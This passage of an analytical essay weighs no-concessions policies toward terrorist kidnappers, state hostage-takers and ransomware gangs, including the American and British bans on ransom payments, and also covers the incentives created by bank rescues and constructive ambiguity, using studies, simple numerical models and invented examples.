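*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical evidence for the pledge. It analyses kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 with a model that estimates when the underlying rate jumped. It compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession.

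| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Depending on the group of countries, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged an estimated 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period. The 87 per cent figure is for the United States and Britain. It is the increase they avoided by conceding less often, not a fall in the number of their citizens kidnapped by terrorists.

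The table shows that the pledge only loosely matched what happened. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from the ten paying countries. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions, and that the Reagan administration made others in secret. Even after 2001, the rates differed only modestly, at about 11 per cent for American hostages and 24 per cent for hostages from the paying countries. In the invented example, that difference would change the decision of only the group with a 20 per cent chance of failure, whose threshold is 18 per cent.

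I doubt that concessions caused the whole increase. A group that controls territory and has experienced negotiators is likely to win more concessions and also to kidnap more people, so concessions and kidnappings would rise together even if no kidnapper paid attention to earlier cases. Argentina's history is more direct evidence, because guerrillas there turned to companies when the government refused to concede. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In neighbouring Uruguay, guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, which a single kidnapping could bring in Argentina.

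### What happens to the hostages

The pledge looks worse in studies that follow people after their capture. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) used public sources to compile data on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001. Captors murdered 90 of them, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. Islamic State (ISIS) held 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14. It also held four Americans there and murdered three of them, and the fourth died in captivity.

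New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens who were kidnapped. It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. These counts are a weak test of deterrence because they do not adjust for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. If twice as many Americans as French people were in such places, for instance, each American there would have been less likely to be kidnapped than each French person.

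Comparing one country before and after a policy change avoids some of these difficulties. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, including Germaneau's, came after that attempt. But this doesn't isolate the effect of refusing to pay, because five of the hostages died in rescues or in reprisal for raids that France had carried out or threatened. France also never stopped paying entirely, and paid ISIS in 2014.

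Jenkins discusses *Held Hostage*, a 2015 study from the American military academy at West Point, in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton calculated that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. On the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, there would be 187 kidnappings if a government concedes for every 100 if it refuses. At the American death rate, 47 hostages would die if it refuses, compared with about 22 if it concedes and the rate for other Westerners applies. Refusal would save hostages' lives only if the death rate under it were below about 22 per cent.

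The comparison is unfair to the pledge because jihadists were at war with the United States and would probably have killed many Americans whatever its policy on ransoms. British policy was the same for all kidnappers, but jihadists killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other groups killed 6 per cent of theirs. However, Loertscher and Milton note that France has a similar reputation among jihadists, and its hostages are released much more often. The policy therefore probably explains part of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

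The calculation also counts only hostage deaths. It leaves out what the survivors among the 87 extra hostages would suffer in captivity if the government conceded, and the people terrorists would kill using the ransom money. Al-Qaeda's branches in North Africa and Yemen have depended on ransoms for much of their income, whereas New America considers kidnapping Westerners a minor source of revenue for ISIS. I think the case for refusing to pay a group that depends on ransoms is much stronger than the case for a general pledge, and it rests more on the harm the money would do than on the safety of future hostages.

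### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues find that concessions encourage kidnapping, while New America and the West Point study find no sign that kidnappers prefer the citizens of countries that pay. Both could be right, because many kidnappers seize whoever is available and learn the victim's nationality later. In some places, criminal gangs sell their captives to terrorist groups. If such a gang hears that France has paid a large ransom, it may take more foreigners of every nationality. Kidnappings of French people and Americans would then rise together, and a comparison between countries would show no difference even though the ransom caused the rise.

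A government may find the pledge less attractive because other countries share its benefits. If the United States refuses to pay, its own hostages are more likely to die, while any resulting fall in kidnappings also protects French and German travellers. France can get its citizen back by paying, and any resulting rise in kidnappings endangers travellers from other countries too. A pledge kept by every government might deter kidnappers who would ignore a pledge from only two.

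Poor records make it hard to test such explanations. Governments that pay usually deny it, and someone who appears to have escaped may have been ransomed by an intermediary. In 2014, Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis from al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. Everyone involved denied paying, but Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans, so many people assumed that the group had received something. If researchers count paid releases as refusals, they will underestimate the difference between the two policies. Terrorists can make the opposite mistake and assume that a genuine rescue was a disguised deal.

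There are also few cases. A database that Jenkins uses lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. The total was 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the following decade, but these changes mostly follow the wars and crime waves of the time, including a surge of ransom kidnapping in Colombia in the 1990s. Unknown perpetrators, probably mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356, and a gang that wants cash has no reason to care whether a government or a family pays.

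Other kidnappers have little interest in money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, points out that terrorists usually make political demands first and ask for money as a fallback. ISIS reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley. In Selten's model, a kidnapper interested in money would never demand so much that the family offers nothing. ISIS could gain recruits and publicity by killing Foley, which puts it closer to the last row of the earlier table, where a pledge has no effect on whether the group attacks.

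### Exceptions to the pledge

The American pledge has always been narrower than it sounds. The government does not stop other governments from making concessions for American hostages, and it has long let families and employers pay. In 1985, hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the hijackers freed the last hostages, but denied any connection. The United States could say that it had conceded nothing, but a kidnapper cares about the chance that somebody will concede, which is q in the model.

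The United States directly broke its pledge in the mid-1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran, which was supposed to use its influence over the Lebanese groups holding Americans to get them released. The groups released individual hostages as the weapons arrived, but kidnappers also took more people, which gave them a reserve to trade. The model predicts this when a threatener learns that the target concedes. The scandal that followed may have made later presidents more careful, since they had seen how much a secret breach could hurt a president at home. The share of American cases ending in a concession fell after 2001, but that was many years later and other things had changed.

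Prisoner exchanges are harder to classify. In 2014, the United States released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Officials could present this as an ordinary wartime exchange because the United States had not designated the Taliban as a terrorist group. Treating soldiers differently from other captives makes sense, since soldiers accept greater risks and expect their government to bring them home. Jenkins thinks that terrorists may not understand this distinction, and that it can look inconsistent to outsiders. A group holding an aid worker has good reason to cite the Bergdahl exchange as a precedent. No study has isolated the effect of that exchange on later kidnappings.

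In June 2015, President Obama announced that the government would not prosecute families who paid ransoms. Many people took this as a change in policy, partly because officials had warned at least two families of ISIS hostages that paying could be a crime. Jenkins says it confirmed existing practice, and that the Justice Department had never intended to prosecute. The announcement may still have affected the pledge's credibility, because a kidnapper who had thought American families were afraid to pay now knew that they could pay without being prosecuted. New America counted at least six Americans released in the following year and a half, but none of those it could identify had been held by jihadists, so their release is weak evidence about the groups that the pledge mainly concerns.

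### Italy's freeze on family assets

A government's pledge not to pay kidnappers does not stop a victim's family from paying, and Italy tried to address this with a law passed in 1991. Prosecutors freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives so that the family cannot easily raise a ransom. The law resembles Schelling's time lock on a bank vault, since a family with no access to its money cannot pay, however much it wants to. A kidnapper who knows this should have little reason to kidnap for ransom.

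A family's money is harder to lock up than the cash in a vault, because relatives can borrow from friends, use savings abroad, or pay before anyone tells the police. The last possibility matters most, because hiding the kidnapping also makes the kidnapper harder to catch. In the example from Selten's model, suppose the freeze limits the family to $500,000. With a one-in-four chance of capture, the kidnapper now loses $125,000 on average, so he would do better not to kidnap anyone. But if families respond by avoiding the police and the chance of capture drops to one in ten, he gains $250,000 on average, which is half his profit without the freeze but still enough to make kidnapping worthwhile.

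There is little evidence about the effect of the freeze. Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time "with little apparent effect", but gives no figures. Ransom kidnapping did become rare in Italy during the 1990s, but it had been falling since its peak in the late 1970s and the police had become better at finding the gangs, so the freeze may not have caused the decline. A convincing test would have to include kidnappings that families never reported, which the law may have made more common.

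### When the kidnapper is a state

Some governments arrest foreigners on weak or invented charges and then trade them for prisoners, money or policy changes, a practice often called hostage diplomacy. These governments face little of what deters an ordinary kidnapper. A state that controls its own airports and courts runs almost no risk that the arrest will fail, and no police force will arrest its officials. It also loses little if the other side refuses, since it can easily keep one more person in prison. If f and R are both zero in Lapan and Sandler's condition, the arrest is worthwhile at any chance of a concession above zero, so only a perfectly credible pledge would deter it.

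The United States has made no such pledge about states that detain its citizens, and has openly traded prisoners with them. Russia arrested the basketball player Brittney Griner in February 2022 and released her that December in exchange for the arms dealer Viktor Bout. In March 2023, it arrested the journalist Evan Gershkovich. It released him in August 2024 as part of a larger exchange for prisoners including Vadim Krasikov, whom a German court had convicted of a murder in Berlin. These events do not show that the first exchange caused Gershkovich's arrest, because Russia had already been holding another American, Paul Whelan, since 2018.

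In September 2023, Iran released five Americans after the United States released five Iranians and allowed $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran was supposed to spend it only on humanitarian goods. In July 2025, Venezuela released ten Americans and US residents under an arrangement in which El Salvador freed 252 Venezuelans whom the United States had deported there.

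These trades also bring back people who might otherwise spend decades in prison. Governments find it especially hard to refuse them because the family can campaign for years, and the prisoner's name and face become familiar. In the model's terms, the prisoner becomes more valuable after the arrest, so a government that meant to refuse at the start may later find that it cannot. A state can easily wait for this, while a gang in hiding risks discovery every day.

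The United States has traded for the release of detained citizens, but it has also increasingly tried to penalise the arrests themselves. An executive order in July 2022 declared hostage-taking and wrongful detention a national emergency and authorised sanctions on those responsible. Another, in September 2025, allowed the secretary of state to designate a country as a "state sponsor of wrongful detention", which can bring sanctions, export controls and limits on Americans' travel there.

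In the model, a penalty works by making R negative. Suppose the state gains 10 from a concession and loses 2 from the penalty if it gets no concession. The arrest is then worthwhile only if the chance of a concession is above one in six. If the penalty applies whether or not the United States concedes, the threshold rises to one in five. But lifting the penalty may become part of the next bargain. The state could then recover its loss by releasing the prisoner, and ask for something more as well. Limits on travel are less vulnerable to this because they reduce the number of people the state can arrest, whatever it expects Washington to do afterwards.

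## Legal bans on ransomware payments

Italy tried to stop families from paying kidnappers by freezing the families' assets. Some governments have similarly tried to stop payments to ransomware gangs, which break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its files, and demand money to unlock them or keep them private. A legal ban on paying imposes a refusal policy on every organisation it covers, including those that would rather pay.

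### Why victims pay

When ransomware hit Lake City, Florida, in June 2019, the city lost the use of its email, phone lines and utility records for weeks. According to Stateline's *Ransomware Attacks Prompt Tough Question for Local Officials* (2020), the attackers asked for about $750,000 and the city's own attempt to recover its data failed. The city then paid about $500,000. Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, contrast such payments with Atlanta's refusal to pay $51,000 in 2018, after which it spent $17 million rebuilding its systems. Some of that money may have bought better systems, but even a tenth of the $17 million would have been 33 times the ransom.

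The victim makes the same comparison as the yielding target in the 100/96/94 model, but the attacker is in a stronger position than that model's threatener, who lost 1 by carrying out the threat. A ransomware gang has already locked the files when it makes its demand, so it can punish a refusal by keeping the key, and it loses nothing by doing so. The victim has more reason to doubt the gang's promise, since a victim who pays may never receive a working key.

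The gang bears its costs before it demands a ransom, when it breaks in and spreads through the network. If this work costs $10,000 and the ransom would be $500,000, the attack is worthwhile when the chance of payment is above 2 per cent. A refusal policy deters such a gang only if victims almost never break it, or if the gang could earn more by attacking somebody else.

### When a ban would leave victims better off

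Each payment also encourages attacks on others. Dey and Lahiri modeled this effect with two firms that face possible attacks in every period. A breached firm can pay a ransom r or refuse and bear a larger loss c. If n firms paid in the last period, each firm's chance of a breach in this one is β(1 + nα), where β is the risk if neither firm paid and α measures how much each payment encourages attackers. Firms value a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today.

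With β = 0.1, α = 2 and δ = 0.9, the chance of a breach is 10 per cent if neither firm paid, 30 per cent if one did and 50 per cent if both did. One payment adds 20 percentage points to each firm's risk, or 0.4 expected breaches across the two firms, which is 0.36 after discounting. If the firms always pay, each extra breach leads to another payment, which raises the risk again. One payment therefore ends up costing the two firms a combined r/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56r. A firm that considers only its own costs ignores the part that the other firm bears.

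| Loss from refusing, as a multiple of the ransom | Without a ban | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.22 | Both refuse | None |
| 1.22 to 1.28 | One pays, one refuses | Lowers the total cost but hurts the firm that would pay |
| 1.28 to 1.56 | Both pay | Helps both |
| Above 1.56 | Both pay | Hurts both |

In the third row, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and they can't solve it with tit for tat because neither can see whether the other has paid. A ban solves it. In the last row, refusing is so expensive that the firms are better off paying, even though this leads to more attacks.

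Atlanta's loss was more than 300 times the ransom. With more victims, each payment does more damage to others, and a ban helps over a wider range. But under the same formula, a ban at Atlanta's ratio would be worthwhile only if each payment caused very nearly one further payment. The model holds c fixed, but organisations that know they cannot pay may keep better backups, which would reduce their losses.

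The model also treats the attacker as a risk that rises and falls with the money paid, not as a player who sets the ransom. Dey and Lahiri's later paper, *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, considers both kinds of attacker. If attackers do not act strategically, taxes or subsidies could discourage payment, so a complete ban is unnecessary. Strategic attackers could respond to a tax or subsidy in ways that make victims more willing to pay, and a ban may then be the only remedy. For example, a gang that learns of a tax on ransoms could lower its demand until paying is again cheaper than refusing.

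### American bans on public bodies

North Carolina passed the first state ban, and Florida followed a few months later, in 2022.

| | Who may not pay | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State agencies, local governments, public schools, community colleges and the state university | None |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | None in the statute |
| Ohio, from September 2025 | Local public bodies | Payment allowed if the body's own legislature approves it |
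| United Kingdom, proposed | The public sector and operators of critical infrastructure | None announced |

North Carolina also forbids public bodies from communicating with the attackers, so a public body cannot negotiate, stall or ask for proof that the decryption key works. It must also consult the state's technology department. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* covers attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom, but it seems to leave out those who only steal files and threaten to publish them.

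Florida's ban, in the Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023), is a single sentence with no mention of a penalty. It would now bar Lake City from paying a ransom. StateScoop notes that the ban does not cover schools or universities.

Ohio requires local governments to approve ransomware payments publicly rather than banning the payments. According to *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025), a local body must pass a resolution or ordinance explaining why payment is in its best interest. This makes it hard to pay quietly, and a council may be reluctant to defend a payment to voters. But each approval also shows other gangs which councils pay and why.

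Other American proposals have stalled. A New York senator's bill never reached the Senate floor, and one in Arizona failed without a committee hearing, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). The federal government says it will not pay ransoms itself. According to Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges*, federal officials also considered a national ban on most payments, with waivers. No such ban followed.

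Australia considered a general ban after large data thefts in 2022 but decided instead to make larger businesses report any ransom they pay. France has gone further towards accepting payment by allowing insurers, since 2023, to reimburse victims who file a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours.

### The British proposal

The British government already refuses to pay ransoms from central funds. In January 2025 it began consulting on a wider ban that would also cover local government and the operators of critical infrastructure, some of them private companies. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), published that July, reports that 72 per cent of those who answered the question on the ban supported it and 23 per cent opposed it. The respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent the public. Six in ten expected the ban to deter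 attacks on the bodies it covered, though only 54 per cent of those answering for organisations did.

The consultation also proposed that victims outside the ban should tell the government before paying a ransom. Officials would offer advice and could block a payment that might go to a sanctioned group or break the law on terrorist finance. Otherwise the victim would decide whether to pay. Among respondents, 47 per cent supported an economy-wide duty of this kind and 44 per cent opposed it, with individuals much more supportive than organisations. Respondents wanted to know how long officials would take, since a firm with no working computers may have only days to decide.

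For a time the ban seemed to have lost momentum. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* called it striking that the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, did not mention the ban. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that the ban would be part of the National Security Bill. The ban is not yet law, and the government has given no starting date.

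Under the December plan, medium and large firms would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they paid, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement did not mention the earlier idea of having firms notify the authorities before paying. A report after payment can help the police, but it comes too late for officials to suggest an alternative. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* adds that the ban should also cover threats to publish stolen data, which North Carolina's wording appears to leave out.

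### Whether attackers choose their victims

The government argues that criminals will stop attacking bodies that cannot pay. This requires criminals to know about the ban, believe that victims will obey it, and choose their victims accordingly.

Many experts doubt that attackers choose their targets so carefully. In February 2025, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, held a workshop with 38 specialists and officials, which MacColl, Mott and Ellis (2025) wrote up in *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*. Some participants thought the ban unlikely to reduce attacks much because most attackers are opportunistic (Help Net Security, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026). MacColl told The Times that it would probably take a full ban to make criminals take notice (*Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime*,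 2025).

A gang that breaks in at random still learns whose network it has entered, usually before it encrypts anything, and could leave at that point. *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, an article on an industry website, says that no gang would leave and that gangs would steal data instead. Whether a gang leaves depends on what else it could do with its time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital under a ban pays 5 per cent of the time, a private firm pays 30 per cent of the time, and each ransom is $500,000. An attack then brings in an average of $25,000 from the hospital or $150,000 from the firm. A gang with time for only one attack would choose the firm, but if it had time for both and each attack cost $10,000, it would attack the hospital too, because it would still expect a profit.

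Critics of the ban often say both that attackers will ignore it and that they will move to victims it does not cover. These objections conflict when applied to a single gang, because a gang that moves in response to the ban has not ignored it and has stopped attacking the organizations it covers. The ban could still fail overall if some gangs ignore it and others move.

Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, gave The Record a different reason to expect attacks to continue. He argued that gangs know more states would pass bans if the first ones worked, so it is in their interest to keep attacking states that have them. This reputational motive can make an unprofitable threat worth carrying out. But a gang that spends a week attacking a school that will not pay is the only one to lose that week's work, while rival gangs share the benefit of discouraging further bans. Callow's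 argument is therefore more convincing if a few gangs dominate than if there are many small ones.

### Attacks on firms outside the ban

Moving attacks from hospitals to private firms could still be an improvement, since a shop can usually close for a week with less harm than an emergency ward. But hospitals may depend on some of the firms that a ban does not cover. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that analyses samples for several public hospitals. Libnanews' *Rançongiciels : Londres veut interdire aux hôpitaux et aux écoles de payer* reports that hospitals in south-east London had to postpone operations and appointments. If a ban left out such a supplier, gangs could put pressure on a hospital through a company that was free to pay.

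In the consultation, 62 per cent of respondents wanted the ban to include suppliers of the organisations it covers, and 27 per cent did not. Some respondents objected that it would be hard to decide which suppliers to include and that the extra restrictions could overburden smaller businesses. A complete ban would avoid the need to decide, but the government considers it disproportionate to forbid every private company to pay. Even under a complete ban, gangs could still target foreign victims.

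### Hidden payments and fines

A victim can also pay in secret. Dey and Lahiri mention a company that claimed to recover files with its own technology but was secretly paying the ransoms and charging its clients a premium. A public body could use a similar firm without asking how it worked.

Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, which owns The Record, warned that a secret payment gives the gang a new means of extortion. If a school pays through a contractor and records the money as a monthly fee, the gang can demand more for not revealing that the school broke the law. The ban thus gives the school a second reason to pay. But Liska also noted that state bodies are already among the least likely victims to pay because they usually have to report their spending.

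A fine for paying a ransom has much the same effect as the tax in Dey and Lahiri's later model. If recovery would cost a hospital £10 million, the ransom is £1 million and the fine is £2 million, the hospital still saves £7 million by paying. The fine would have to exceed £9 million to deter payment, and a gang could offset a fine slightly above that by lowering its demand.

Prosecuting managers could work better because they would bear the penalty themselves. A hospital manager who paid illegally would be risking their own freedom to protect patients, whereas the bank teller in the acid robbery gave up somebody else's money to protect their own face. In the consultation, 44 per cent of respondents thought civil penalties appropriate and 31 per cent criminal ones (they could choose both). Some objected that prosecution would punish the victim and drive payments further underground. A prosecutor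 might also hesitate to charge someone who had paid to keep patients alive, and gangs could expect that.

### When a hospital cannot work

Supporters of a ban reply that payment does not guarantee recovery. North Carolina sends a task force that includes technology officials and the National Guard to help victims. According to the state's chief risk officer, the team can concentrate on restoring services because it does not have to decide whether to pay. That helps in an emergency, but recovery can still take weeks.

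Liska called the American bans "all stick and no carrot". Banning payments costs nothing, but many small towns cannot afford a full-time security employee. Britain's December announcement included £90 million alongside the ban, but that money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which would still be allowed to pay. A separate £154 million from the Budget is for the country's broader cyber defences. Jen Ellis, who co-wrote the RUSI report, thinks a ban could push organisations to prepare better, though she doubts it would stop the attacks.

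An exemption for emergencies would prevent the worst outcomes, but attackers would learn from it how much harm they need to do. If a hospital may pay once patients are at risk, a gang has reason to lock the intensive care records as well as the payroll, and to choose hospitals over town halls. In the consultation, 43 per cent were in favour of exceptions, mostly citing danger to life, national security and critical services, and 40 per cent were against.

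Making the exemption harder to obtain helps somewhat. A bill in Pennsylvania would have allowed public bodies to pay only if the governor declared a disaster, so a gang would have had to cause a disaster to get paid. A ban with no exemption gives a gang no set level of damage to aim for, provided everyone expects the government to keep the ban. But a government with a majority can change the law within days if enough lives depend on it. The ban makes conceding slower and more embarrassing, which is enough against a gang that wants quick money, but perhaps not against one that has shut down a country's hospitals.

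### What the figures show

Neither North Carolina nor Florida appears to have published a count of attacks on covered bodies before and after its ban, and no academic study seems to provide one. In 2022 Liska said he was surprised that gangs had not attacked North Carolina more, since he thought they might take the ban as a challenge, but this was an impression from the first few months. The industry article on North Carolina claims that attacks on American cities increased after mayors pledged in 2019 not to pay, but the pledge was not binding, and gangs may have been attacking more organisations of every kind.

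Even a good count of attacks would be hard to interpret, because the numbers are small. Stateline reported at least 113 successful attacks on American state and local governments in 2019, just over two per state on average. If a ban halved the number in one state, the drop could easily look like chance. Schools might offer a better test, because North Carolina's ban covers them and Florida's does not. If bans deter, attacks on schools should have fallen in North Carolina compared with Florida, while attacks on city governments, which both bans cover, should show no such difference.

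Broader surveys do show a fall in attacks. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (2024) found that ransomware had hit 34 per cent of the state and local bodies it surveyed, 51 per cent fewer than before. Sophos sells security products and gains from public concern about attacks, so that interest would not lead it to invent a decline. But bans in two American states could not have halved the rate across the whole sector. The survey also found that recovery had become more expensive, which gives the remaining victims more reason to pay.

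Ransomware payments also fell in 2025, for the second year in a row, to about $820 million. Help Net Security attributes this estimate to Chainalysis, a blockchain-analysis company that sells tracing services to investigators and businesses. Fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Bans probably do not explain the fall, because the British one did not exist and the American ones covered bodies that seldom paid anyway. Better backups, police action and distrust of the gangs' promises are more plausible causes, though the figures do not show how much each contributed. The rate can also fall even if no victim becomes less willing to pay, because gangs may attack more organisations that would never have paid.

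The British ban would probably reduce that income only slightly. Participants in the RUSI workshop thought British victims were a single-digit percentage of the world's total. If British victims made 5 per cent of payments, and bodies covered by the ban made a fifth of those, a ban that everyone obeyed would cost the gangs about $8 million a year.

Backups and bans also affect different victims. In Dey and Lahiri's model, an organisation that can recover cheaply refuses to pay even without a ban. As backups improve, more organisations can recover cheaply, and those still paying are increasingly the ones that refusal would ruin. A ban is most likely to harm these organisations, but the gangs also depend on their payments.

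## Bank rescues and deliberately vague rescue policies

If a ransom ban exempted hospitals, gangs would know how much damage they must do to get paid. Large banks have long had something like this exemption. Governments let ordinary companies go bankrupt, but they often rescue a bank whose failure would hurt depositors, borrowers and other banks. They tend to do so whenever the failure would cost more than the rescue, whether or not they announce this rule. A bank can exploit the rule by making its own failure more expensive, without threatening anybody.

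### How a bank becomes worth rescuing

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, gives an example of a bank whose assets have fallen in value from 100 to 80. They are worth 80 only if the bank stays open, and would sell for 50 if it closed. The bank owes 90, partly to state-insured depositors and partly to uninsured lenders. If it closes, the proceeds go first to the insured depositors, and the state covers any shortfall in their repayment. If the state rescues the bank, it ensures that every creditor is repaid in full, which costs it 90 − 80 = 10.

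The last two rows of the table add invented figures for the damage that a failure would do to the rest of the economy.

| What the bank owes | Cost of closing it | Cost of rescuing it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 insured | 40 | 10 | Rescue |
| 60 insured, 30 uninsured | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 45 insured, 45 uninsured | 0 | 10 | Close |
| Same, with damage of 5 to others | 5 | 10 | Close |
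| A bank three times as large, with damage of 45 to others | 45 | 30 | Rescue |

Freixas deliberately exaggerated the value that closure destroys. He cites Christopher James's estimates that a failed bank's assets are worth about 69 per cent of their original value if the bank keeps running and 66 per cent if it is liquidated. With those figures, closure is already cheaper once uninsured debt reaches 4, so the case for a rescue usually depends on the damage closure would do to others.

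Growth helps a bank only if this damage rises steeply enough with its size, as it does between the last two rows. Large banks then have a reason to grow beyond their efficient size, because lenders who expect a rescue charge them lower interest. A small bank may decide that growing large enough to expect a rescue would cost more than it would save on borrowing.

A bank can make its rescue more likely by becoming hard to replace, as well as by growing. Freixas mentions Johnson Matthey, a London bank that the British authorities rescued mainly because of its role in the gold market. The prospect of rescue also rewards risk-taking. The state pays only when a bank is in trouble, so the guarantee is worth more to a bank that is more likely to get into trouble.

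### Failing together

Small banks can get the same protection by failing at the same time as others. When one bank fails alone, a healthy rival can usually buy it. When many fail, the survivors don't have enough money to buy them all, so the government has to choose between rescuing them and selling their assets to people who will run them less well. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows that this gives banks a reason to take the same risks as each other.

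Suppose two banks each have a one-in-ten chance of failing (all numbers here are invented). Both fail one time in a hundred if they lend to unrelated industries, and one time in ten if they lend to the same industry. A bank that survives alone gains 2 by buying its rival cheaply, while a joint rescue leaves each bank's owners with 5. On average, each bank gets 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.23 from these events if the two lend to different industries, and 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 if they lend to the same one. The banks therefore choose the same industry, which makes a joint failure ten times as likely.

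In this example, a bank's owners gain from copying whenever a rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival. The government could therefore stop the copying by taking most of the shares in any bank it rescues, so that the owners keep less than 2. But Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners with too small a stake may run the bank badly. If the government therefore has to leave them a stake large enough to make copying worthwhile, it can only discourage copying by promising to close both banks if they fail, and it will not want to keep that promise when they do.

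When the banks differ in size, the small one has more reason to copy the large one. A large bank prefers to be healthy when a small one fails so that it can buy it, but a small bank can rarely buy a large one. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. That fits their model, but the regional banks may also have assumed that the large banks knew more, or their managers may have expected less blame for bad loans if other banks had made them too.

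### How this differs from a threat

A bank that grows or copies its rivals makes no demands, and its managers may never think about the government. Unlike the threatener in the 100/96/94 model, it also has no credibility problem, because if it runs out of money, its failure causes the harm without any further choice by the bank.

When the government has to decide, it faces a warning rather than a threat, because a reputation for refusing would not make the bank solvent. But some of the harm exists only because the bank expected a rescue and grew accordingly. In this respect, the bank most resembles the people who built houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. A refusal policy would have to influence banks years earlier, when they choose their size and their loans. A government that adopts one today still has to deal with the banks that grew under the old policy.

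### Rescue with some probability

Central banks have traditionally practiced constructive ambiguity, which means they do not say in advance whom they will rescue. They argue that a bank sure of help would take more risk. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer whose account of emergency lending central bankers still cite, wanted everyone to know the policy beforehand. Freixas also finds the central banks' argument incomplete, because rational banks can work out what an authority will do even if it says nothing.

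His model offers a different justification. Suppose a bank's failure does more damage the more uninsured debt it has, so the authority wants banks to have less of it. The authority can promise a chance of rescue to banks that keep this debt low, and close any other bank that fails.

In an invented example, the failure of a bank with high uninsured debt costs society 11, and rescuing it costs 15. If the bank has low uninsured debt, failure costs 8 and rescue costs 12. The bank would give up its extra debt for at least a one-in-five chance of rescue.

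| Policy | What the bank does | Average cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never rescue | Chooses high debt | 11.0 |
| Always rescue banks with low debt | Chooses low debt | 12.0 |
| Rescue one in five banks with low debt | Chooses low debt | 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8 |

Freixas's authority therefore uses a small chance of rescue as a cheap reward for good behaviour, whereas the coin toss in the threat models discouraged a threatener by making its reward less certain. If the authority could not commit itself, it would always close a bank like this one, so commitment leads it to rescue more banks.

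The result holds only if the authority can observe the bank's uninsured debt and the market knows and believes the probability of rescue. If the damage from a failure did not depend on this debt, a definite policy of rescue or closure would be best. If uninsured lenders monitor the bank and make it safer, the authority may want more of this debt, and might rescue only banks that have enough.

Committing to the probability is also difficult. In the example, closing a failed bank costs the authority 8 and rescuing it costs 12, so the authority has a reason to ignore a draw that selects a rescue. In *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, Eijffinger and Nijskens consider an authority that is instead tempted to rescue, because never rescuing is too costly to be credible, though always rescuing encourages recklessness. They also find that committing to a rescue probability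 can lead a bank to hold more than the minimum capital and cash, unless these are too expensive.

None of this is a reason for an authority to keep its probabilities secret. Freixas argues for secrecy because the authority often has to decide overnight, using information that outsiders cannot check, and a detailed published formula would prevent it from using everything it knows. He would give the decision to a public body with a long horizon and a reputation for keeping to its policy. This depends heavily on the body's reputation, because outsiders who see neither the formula nor the random draw can hardly tell whether it has followed its policy.

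### A government that does not know

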